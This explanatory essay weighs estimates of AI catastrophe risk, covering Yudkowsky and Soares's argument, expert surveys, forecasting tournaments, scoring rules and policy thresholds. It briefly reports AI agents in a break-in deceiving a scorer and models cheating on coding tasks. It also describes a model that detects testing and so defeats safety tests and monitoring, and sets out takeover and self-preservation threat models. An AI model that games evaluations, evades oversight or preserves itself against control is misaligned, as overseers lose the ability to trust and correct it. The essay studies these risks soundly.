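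Yampolskiy's figure is too high even at the most generous of these rates. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his argument is flawed, and an even chance of survival if it is, the probability of catastrophe can't be higher than 99.95%.

Some very confident predictions need no correction of this kind. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, who has bought a lottery ticket. You may have misunderstood the lottery, or it may be rigged. But you have no more reason to think it is rigged in Bob's favour than in anyone else's, so his chance of winning stays tiny even if your argument is wrong.

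Predicting extinction would be like predicting that Bob's ticket will lose if anyone who knew nothing else should expect disaster, as MIRI in effect believes. The 90% in the third row of the table represents that view. But if the argument fails because training steers goals better than Yudkowsky and Soares think, the comparison with losing tickets fails too, and the 90% would need support from an argument that doesn't depend on the same premises.

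### Disputes over the premises

Critics of the book have focused on whether training really fails to pass on goals. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* uses the book's own example of evolution against it, noting that most people still want children, and want their own rather than those of a genetically superior donor. Evolution's "goal" has thus carried over to the modern world better than the ice cream example suggests. Models that learn to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also tend to follow them in other languages and in programming. Kraus adds that nobody oversaw evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, test a model and change course.

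Harms accepts that human foresight helps but doubts there is enough of it. Developers can't easily train a model for technologies that nobody has invented, just as evolution couldn't prepare people for contraception. Harms also thinks that no current AI is aligned, and that today's models seem friendly mainly because they are too weak to do much harm. The Hugging Face break-in gives this view some support, but it is poor evidence of how a better-trained successor would behave.

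Another dispute is whether AI could help solve the problem. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes how this might work. Developers train a system to do research that would take a human expert a year, and they can still check that research. They then ask the system to build a trustworthy one for two-year tasks. Each system builds the next in this way, so none has to align one vastly smarter than itself.

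Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too smart and too dangerous to trust. According to Kraus, their online supplement adds that humans can't tell which proposed solutions are right. A commenter on the essay makes the more practical objection that Claude still cheats on hour-long programming tasks, where cheating is fairly easy to detect. Alignment research is much harder to check. So the plan depends on whether developers can build an AI that reliably does year-long research projects before they build a dangerous one, and nobody has shown whether they can.

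Kraus also questions whether a misaligned superintelligence would succeed. Companies could protect their models from theft, laboratories could screen orders for dangerous material, and cheaper AI systems could monitor the powerful ones. Inventing new weapons may take experiments that nobody can rush. There could also be billions of other capable AI agents by then, and some might side with people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate with one another. This reply assumes that alignment has failed for nearly all of them, so it adds little for anyone who doubts the premise about goals.

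The sharpest disagreement is about how suddenly the danger would arrive. The claim that people get only one attempt depends on a fairly clear divide between systems that are safe to study and systems that can kill everyone. Astral Codex Ten complains that the book's fictional scenario creates this divide with an invented technique that suddenly makes an AI called Sable much smarter. The review argues that if the authors think such a jump is likely, they should have spent more time defending it. If progress were gradual, developers might catch misaligned systems while those were still too weak to overpower humanity.

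Part of the scenario can now be compared with real events. Kraus points out that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, when it finishes training, yet its makers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects AI when things go wrong. Mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. By then, California had a law on the most powerful models, outside evaluators had examined both OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI had shelved a model that failed its safety tests. People were more alert than in the story, but California alleges that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only from the victim, which is a reason not to trust that alertness too much.

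*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* concludes that the book's arguments fit any probability of an AI takeover between 10% and 90%. Harms comes close to agreeing, describing the book as a short introduction for the general public and arguing that a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as its authors has made an error. Their near-certainty comes from years of looking for solutions without finding any.

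That experience deserves some weight, but outsiders can't check it, and other researchers with long experience have reached lower estimates. On the IPCC's grid, the evidence for near-certain extinction is limited and the agreement is low, which is far too weak to justify calling extinction "virtually certain".

### Earlier predictions of disaster

People have confidently predicted the end of the world many times, and none of these predictions has come true. Their failure shows that a plausible story of catastrophe is easy to write and hard to refute, which is a reason to lower P(A), the chance that a new story of this kind is sound. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence itself, because if a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to count it.

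Astral Codex Ten compares two predictions of disaster. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, but the predicted disaster never came. In early 2020, while covid-19 was still mostly confined to China, journalists dismissed warnings of a pandemic as speculative, and the warnings proved correct. Anyone who generalises from only one of these cases will reach the wrong conclusion.

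Some predictions also fail because people act on them. Quirk observes that those who expected a nuclear war to destroy everything were right about the danger but underestimated humanity's ability to avoid it. A conditional prediction isn't refuted when its condition is never met, so the book's title could still be true if countries ban superintelligence and everyone lives.

Yudkowsky and Soares's list of easy calls is not a track record. Quirk searched their book for the phrase "easy call" and found about a dozen examples. Roughly half concern superintelligence, so nobody can check them yet. Most of the others are safe predictions, such as that Stockfish will beat you at chess. They deliberately include one failure. In 1972 it would have been an easy call that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die when her aircraft broke up at about 10,000 metres, but she survived. A useful track record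 would list every prediction that Yudkowsky and Soares had called easy in advance and show how many came true.

### Claims that the risk is close to zero

The same tests apply to very low estimates. Suppose an argument puts the chance of extinction by AI at 0.01%. If there is an 80% chance that the argument is sound, and extinction is 10% likely if it isn't, the formula gives 2%, which is 200 times as high. The same doubts lowered the 99% estimate to 81%, so their proportional effect is far greater on very low estimates.

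Multiplying probabilities can also make the risk look too low. If five safeguards each have a 75% chance of working and are independent, the chance that all five fail is only about 0.1%. But they may not be independent, because a model that can detect when people are testing it could defeat safety tests, monitoring and staged release all at once.

Many dismissals don't include a calculation. Astral Codex Ten lists some common ones, including that nothing can destroy humanity because nothing ever has, and that the real danger is something else, such as the people who own AI companies. The first argument would rule out every new event. The second is a false choice, because both dangers could be real.

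El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes a more substantial case. The paper, dated 30 November 2025, divides the argument for extinction into three links and compares each with the evidence from 2023 to 2025. It reports no sustained self-improvement by AI systems, no autonomous strategic awareness, and no lethal misalignment that people can't correct. El Louadi doesn't give a probability, but claims that the evidence refutes each link and that fear of superintelligence mainly distracts people from surveillance and the concentration of power. (Even if the fear does have that effect, this has no bearing on whether it is justified.)

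A year later, the three links are in different conditions:

| Link | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sustained self-improvement without people | Not observed, but AI now does much of the work of improving AI |
| Autonomous strategic awareness | Observed in a limited form |
| Lethal misalignment that nobody can correct | Not observed |

On self-improvement, El Louadi argued that progress depended on people spending ever more money for ever smaller gains. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This contradicts the picture of steadily diminishing returns, but people still direct the research, so it isn't the runaway process some theorists have predicted.

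That picture was doubtful even in 2025. El Louadi supported it by pointing out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the best models were already close to the maximum score of 100, so they couldn't have gained another 16 points however much they improved.

As for strategic awareness, the agents that attacked Hugging Face organised their own efforts to deceive a scorer. A sceptic can fairly reply that chasing a test score is far from planning to take over the world, but El Louadi set no threshold in advance, so a critic can raise the standard after every incident.

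The absence of lethal, uncorrectable misalignment is good news about present systems, but it is weak evidence against the conditional claim, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect to see such misalignment before a system is strong enough to defeat humanity. This also makes their prediction hard to test before it is too late. They could make it easier to test by saying which behaviour in weaker systems would change their minds.

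## Expert forecasts and how far they can be trusted

Arguments about catastrophe convince only some well-informed people, so researchers also collect probability estimates from large groups and report the median. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurately predicting events up to about two years ahead.

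The panel's ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened at all, had a 50% chance of happening by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives rough estimates of 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. These are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure.

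Fifty deaths is fewer than in many plane crashes. The panel also considered a global catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. The experts' median depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
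| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each row assumes a speed of progress, so neither is an overall forecast. If these two speeds were the only possibilities, someone who gave rapid progress a 30% chance would put the risk by 2100 at 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. Someone who gave it an 80% chance would get 8.4%. The two disagree only about how quickly AI will improve, because both use the same risk estimate for each speed.

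### Why another panel gave much higher figures

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report far more alarming numbers in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each danger, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each was over the next five years.

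The average estimated probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% in 18 of 24 risk domains, assuming companies and governments took no new precautions. It was highest for dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). Even with sensible, affordable precautions, five domains stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. By comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 from all AI dangers together at only 1%, even assuming rapid progress.

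Most of the gap comes from how "catastrophic" is defined. Saeri and colleagues defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. An expert could therefore put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% without expecting anyone to die. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

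The fairer comparison is with the smaller event in the institute's survey, which has the same $100 billion threshold. Its forecast probability is about 16% by 2031, close to the Delphi figures for single domains. But 50 deaths would also qualify as the smaller event, which should make it much more likely than anything on the Delphi scale, so other differences must matter too.

The institute asked about an event, while the Delphi scale lets losses build up. In a pilot, Saeri and colleagues set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some AI risks already did more damage than that every year. A domain that cost slightly over $20 billion a year would pass $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. The scale also ignores benefits, and PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panellist complaining about this. If 200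 graphic designers who each earned $50,000 lost a year's work to AI, the damage would count as "substantial", the middle level, even if everyone else gained.

Another difference is that the institute reports medians and the Delphi study reports means, which a few very high estimates can pull upwards. If nine people say 1% and one says 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 5.9%.

The choice of experts probably raised the Delphi figures as well. Some panel members had volunteered, and experts rated only the domains they said they knew, so each domain had between 34 and 163 raters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer, or who specialise in one danger, may worry about it more than others do. They chose specialists because generalist forecasters can't easily distinguish 24 technical risks, and accept that the resulting probabilities may be less accurate.

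It would also be wrong to combine the domains' probabilities as if the dangers were independent. If 18 independent catastrophes each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because the dangers overlap and the experts were never asked for the combined probability. If the dangers overlapped completely, the combined probability would be no higher than the largest single figure, about 22%.

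Even the format of a question can change the answer. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cites a survey in which the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when given as odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the format would probably affect experts and superforecasters less, since most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The commenter answered that even an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would matter. The Delphi experts all answered in percentages.

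Reports can also misstate what a survey asked. The institute once asked its panel what share of the panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as if it were the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the text after readers objected, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). That share and the probability can be very different. If everyone were 77% sure that progress would be slower, and the evidence in 2030 were clear, the share choosing "rapid" would end up close to either 0% or 100%.

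### Individual estimates and Christiano's warning

Well-known people in AI often state their "p(doom)", the probability they give to an AI disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports figures of about 20% for Elon Musk, 10–25% for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10–20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Yampolskiy is at one extreme, with 99.99%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, is near the other and calls such a disaster much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

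These figures don't all measure the same thing. "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, and the time limit is often missing. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans was over 10% "within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes this correctly but gives the deadline as 2030 a few lines later.

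Shendruk mainly objects that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign", based on reputation and not on data. Hinton largely agrees, and told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. A guess can still show what the person believes. Someone who says 15% clearly doesn't think the danger is negligible, but the difference between one person's 10% and another's 20% means very little.

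One striking recent estimate came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and that he hoped governments would slow development. A week later he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers don't slow down.

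Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, but his definition doesn't require any deaths. This explains part, but not all, of the gap between his figures and those of the institute's panel. Even if only one takeover in ten killed more than 10% of humanity, a 50% chance of takeover would imply a 5% chance of global catastrophe within three years, while the panel's median for rapid progress was 1% by 2030.

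Timing may explain more, since the panel answered before the Hugging Face break-in and the autumn's run of mathematical results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano's view changed partly because of hundreds of such results in about a month. His warning is newer evidence about expert opinion, but it comes from one person, and a new survey might show a much smaller shift. Christiano said he was speaking as a private citizen. He doesn't seem to be promoting OpenAI, since he wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft.

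A year without a takeover would hardly test Christiano's forecast. He gives that outcome about 90%, and someone who puts the risk at 1% gives it 99%, so the likelihood ratio is only 0.91. The failure of superintelligence to arrive would be somewhat stronger evidence against his forecast. He gives that about 67%, so if a sceptic gave it 99%, the ratio would be 0.68.

### How to score a forecast

A long record of forecasts is easier to judge than a single forecast. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for their other percentages. Good calibration doesn't by itself make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 20% of days, a forecaster who says "20%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide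 which days to take an umbrella.

Scoring rules also reward forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

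| Forecast of rain | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it stays dry | Logarithmic score if it rains | Logarithmic score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by saying what they believe. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely and says so can expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If they exaggerate and say 90%, they can expect 0.25, which is worse.

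The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most in how they treat a forecaster who is certain and wrong. The worst possible Brier score for a single forecast is 1, and good forecasts afterwards can improve the forecaster's average. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, and their average stays at minus infinity however well they forecast later.

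Even with good scoring rules, separating skill from luck takes many questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time.

### The 2022 tournament and its results

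The largest test of forecasts about human extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. They made forecasts, explained them in writing, and tried to change one another's minds, with prize money for persuasive arguments.

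Few people changed their minds. At the end, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The AI experts also disagreed with each other, with a quarter of them saying 0.25% or less and a quarter saying 12% or more.

In comments on the tournament's announcement, former participants offer some mundane explanations for why people failed to persuade each other. The debate took place in slow written threads, and one person had forgotten their own reasoning by the time feedback arrived. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The failure to agree is therefore weaker evidence of a deep conflict than it would be if everyone had argued face to face.

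By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
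| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' probability of 2.3% has a logarithmic score of −3.8, compared with −2.5 for the experts' 8.6%. The Brier scores are much closer, at 0.95 and 0.84, because the Brier rule is less sensitive to differences between small probabilities.

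If superforecasters gave low estimates of the danger because they expected slow progress, the misses are a good reason for them to raise those estimates. But four questions are weak evidence that the experts should be trusted on AI risk as well, especially since three of them concern tests on which language models tended to improve together. The same participants were too hopeful about other technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million (superforecasters) or 0.60 million (experts) tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

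Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. As individuals, though, neither did better than two simple rules, which were to predict no change or to predict that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. This makes the simple rules hard to beat, but it also makes the results weak evidence of how well people predict sudden change, which matters most for AI catastrophe.

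In the tournament, median forecasts were considerably more accurate than individual ones, though no better than extending the trend. Individual errors partly cancelled, so Shendruk's argument that combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number is too strong as a general rule. But errors cancel only if people err in different directions, and everyone who shares a mistaken picture of superintelligence will err in the same direction.

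The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whom to believe about the long run, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. Most of the questions had nothing to do with AI, so this is only weak evidence that skill makes no difference. Still, neither the worried nor the unworried forecasters had a better record. The next large group of questions will be settled in 2030.

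Scoring the rest of the forecasts would mean waiting until 2100, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this method makes forecasts more accurate when there is little evidence to find. They also point out that the tournament's medians are now public, so a future participant could score well by staying close to them.

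### Whether a record can expose exaggerated fears

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show whose estimates of rare events to trust, because overestimating such events barely changes a forecaster's score under ordinary scoring methods. Comparing past scores therefore wouldn't help someone choose between a forecaster who puts extinction by AI at 1% and one who puts it at one in a million.

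They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F knows every true probability and states it. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so an event with a one in a million chance gets a forecast from G that is 10,000 times too high. F is the better forecaster, but it takes a very long record to show it:

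1. F and G behave differently only when the true probability is below 1%, which is the case for one question in a hundred.
2. On those questions, G's logarithmic score is worse than F's by an average of about 0.0025. Over all questions, that shrinks to 0.000025.
3. Luck makes the scores vary from question to question, with a variance of about 0.1. In an average over *N* questions, the typical effect of luck is therefore about √(0.1/*N*).
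4. For luck to become smaller than G's disadvantage, *N* has to exceed 0.1 ÷ 0.000025², or 160 million.

Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that detecting a habit of overestimating rare events would take around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score. It would take about a trillion under the Brier score, which squares errors and so makes small ones even smaller. They conclude that such a habit is impossible to detect in practice.

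The arithmetic is right, but only for comparing overall averages from different questions. If F and G answered the same questions, luck would affect them equally wherever their forecasts agreed, and a similar calculation shows that about 100,000 questions would be enough. Checking only G's 1% forecasts would be even quicker. By the rule of three, 300 of these forecasts with no events would put the 95% upper limit on the true rate at 1%, so this check would soon expose someone who routinely gives 1% to one-in-a-million events.

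This doesn't make forecasts of AI extinction trustworthy. The 300 questions would have to resemble AI extinction closely enough for skill at answering them to carry over to forecasting it, and no such questions have been settled. Distinguishing a risk of one in 100,000 from one in a million would also take hundreds of thousands of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that no track record can validate anyone's estimate, though more because there is no reference class of similar events than because of the scoring rules.

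They also think the logarithmic score gives forecasters a reason to aim high, since the penalty for a forecast of zero has no limit and the penalty for an overestimate is mild. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%, which is half the higher figure but 500 times the lower one. But 5% is also the right probability for that person to act on. The score would therefore make estimates higher than a typical guess without necessarily making them too high.

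### Who agrees to forecast

People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who fear it are more likely to work on AI safety. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this selection inflates estimates of the risk. They say that a high p(doom), or estimated probability of AI catastrophe, has become a way to show commitment in the safety community. They also suspect that forecasters are biased, because forecasting as a hobby overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks unusually seriously. A shared bias among election forecasters would become obvious after a few elections, but extinction forecasts can't be corrected this way.

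About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, and the experts gave higher estimates. People may go to such meetups because they are already worried, or become worried because of what they hear there, and these figures don't show which.

Larger surveys reach beyond these circles. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who had published AI research for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Roughly 40% of those who answered gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people who answer such a survey may differ from those who don't. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that their respondents don't seem to be accurate forecasters.

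Selection can also produce estimates that are too low. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that people can switch off, and the other sees it as an agent that may resist control. The least worried experts knew the least about the arguments for worry. About 63% of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that most goals give an AI system a reason to preserve itself and gain resources. Field takes this as a sign that the arguments need better explaining, but it may equally be that people who find the worry silly don't read about it. Only 10% of those Field contacted replied, so the respondents may not be representative of AI experts.

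Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving more weight to superforecasters than to AI experts, because trained forecasters have often outperformed specialists. They wrote this in 2024, before the tournament's first results showed that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that the superforecasters were less accurate on AI. A commenter on the tournament's announcement says that some of the most successful forecasting groups, including Samotsvety and the website Metaculus, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter acknowledges that these are only a few cases and that the groups belong to the same community.

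Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters may also underestimate the risk, but they set that possibility aside because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict AI. That is a political position, and it has no bearing on whether the estimates are too high or too low. One reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI would make it worse.

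### What forecasts can support

Forecasts are most useful for harms that someone will measure within a few years. The institute's panel predicted the total losses from online crime that victims will report to the FBI. These totals include crime without AI, but they will be published every year, so anyone can check the forecasts. The last column extends the growth from 2022 to 2025, about 27% a year:

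| Year | Experts, slow AI progress | Experts, rapid AI progress | Recent trend continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $26 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $42 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $86 billion |

The median expert expects growth to slow even if AI improves rapidly. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament were no more accurate than a forecast that the trend would continue, so the last column deserves as much weight as the other two. By the end of 2028 it should be clear whether the experts were too optimistic about fraud.

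Such forecasts still need careful wording. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction because the models had already been released.

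Comparisons between scenarios are also more reliable than the probabilities in them. The median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If everyone on the panel exaggerated both figures tenfold, the first would still be five times the second. This suggests that experts consider speed dangerous, and the main reason they gave is that it leaves society less time to adapt. But the ratio doesn't measure how much slowing down would reduce the risk, because a world with rapid progress may also have fiercer competition and weaker rules, which could account for part of the difference.

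The spread of forecasts for catastrophe is more informative than any single figure. On the IPCC's grid, the evidence behind these forecasts is limited and agreement is low, so there is no good basis for quoting the panel's 10% or Christiano's 50% as the probability. The surveys do establish that many informed people who have thought about the question put the risk well above zero, and that few of them are close to certain.

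## How much certainty is needed before acting

People buy smoke alarms without believing that their house will burn down. If an alarm costs $30 and would halve the damage from a $100,000 fire, it is worth buying when the chance of a fire during its lifetime is above 0.06%, so even someone who is 99.9% sure there will be no fire should buy one.

The standard for believing a claim differs from the standard for acting on it. The evidence doesn't justify being sure that AI will cause a catastrophe, but governments still have to decide whether to act on the possibility. That decision also depends on what they could do and what the downsides would be.

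### The action threshold

Suppose a loss *L* has a probability *p*, and a measure that costs *C* would remove a share *r* of the risk. Without the measure, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, but someone has to pay *C*. The measure is worth taking if

*p* × *L* > *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* + *C*

Subtracting the first term on the right from both sides leaves *p* × *L* × *r* > *C*. The probability therefore has to exceed a threshold:

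*p* > *C* / (*L* × *r*)

A $5 billion measure that removes 10% of the risk of a trillion-dollar loss pays for itself if the loss is more than 5% likely, because 5 ÷ (1,000 × 0.1) = 0.05. Other measures against the same loss have very different thresholds (the figures are invented):

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth taking if the loss is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | $50 million | 1% | 0.5% |
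| Better testing | $5 billion | 10% | 5% |
| Long pause in AI development | $400 billion | 80% | 50% |

Whether the evidence on AI risk is "strong enough to act" depends on the action. Someone who puts the chance of the loss at 2%, for example, should support the reporting rule and oppose the other two.

A forecast of disaster gives only its probability, *p*. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that policymakers also need to know what a particular measure would change, *r*. If the measure backfires, *r* is negative and the measure is unjustified however high *p* is.

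Side benefits lower the threshold. If better testing also prevented $3 billion of ordinary hacking, its net cost would fall to $2 billion and the threshold would fall to 2%. If it prevented $5 billion or more, it would be worth having even if the trillion-dollar loss could never happen.

### Unknown probabilities and unlimited losses

Applying the rule requires a probability, and nobody has a well-founded one for an AI catastrophe. Suppose credible estimates of the chance of the trillion-dollar loss run from 1% to 20%. Across that whole range, the reporting rule is worth its cost and the pause is not. Better testing has an expected net loss of $4 billion at 1% and an expected net gain of $15 billion at 20%. Averaging the estimates would produce an answer, but people would then have much the same disagreement about how much weight each estimate deserves.

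If the loss *L* is infinite, then *p* × *L* × *r* is infinite for any probability above zero, so any measure with the slightest chance of helping is justified, whatever its drawbacks. The same reasoning may also justify the opposite measure. Banning advanced AI might prevent extinction, but it might also prevent the invention of an AI system that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. If preventing extinction and stopping the pandemic each have some tiny probability and an infinite value, the rule can't be used to choose between a ban and no ban.

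Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. They say the reasoning strongly influences people in AI safety, some of whom count everyone who would never be born as part of the loss.

Even counting only people alive today, a very small probability of extinction would be enough to justify acting. At $10 million a life, eight billion deaths would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A $5 billion measure that removed 10% of that risk would be worth taking if extinction were more likely than about one in 1.6 million. Most published estimates are far higher, so nearly every measure that works would pass this test, including some that can't be combined. Governments would then have to choose among them by how much risk each removes for its cost, and the exact probability of extinction would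 matter little to that choice.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. That month, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a short statement on how much evidence such laws need. They argue that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They warn that passing a major law without clearly understanding the risks could do more harm than good.

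They don't define "highly committal", but the phrase fits measures that are expensive or hard to reverse. The threshold rule also requires a higher probability for such measures. In the meantime, they recommend more research on marginal risk, more openness from developers, and an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with monitoring of real use.

Another proposal is to match possible developments to policy responses in advance. For example, legislators might agree that if a controlled trial shows that AI doubles novices' success at making a virus, every company that sells synthetic DNA must screen its orders. People who disagree about how likely that result is could still agree on the response. This approach works best when the warning sign comes well before the harm, and it would fail if the first clear sign were the catastrophe itself.

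A group of 20 scholars, including most of the original 17, developed these ideas in the journal *Science* in July 2025. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) presents the article as a call to put scientific understanding first. The article also argues that policy should speed up the production of evidence, through measures such as legal protection for outside researchers who test AI models. It acknowledges that tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to delay regulation. The article differs from the 2024 statement mainly in emphasis, but the change brings the group closer to its critics.

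Narayanan, who signed both, makes a more political argument with Kapoor in their essay on extinction forecasts. They hold that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a disputed belief that a reasonable person could reject. A government that acts on a forecast, unlike someone predicting the winner of a horse race, has to be able to justify it to the public, especially if the policy burdens some people more than others. Their example is a limit on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The limit would take something valuable from the people and companies that use these models because of a danger whose probability nobody can explain.

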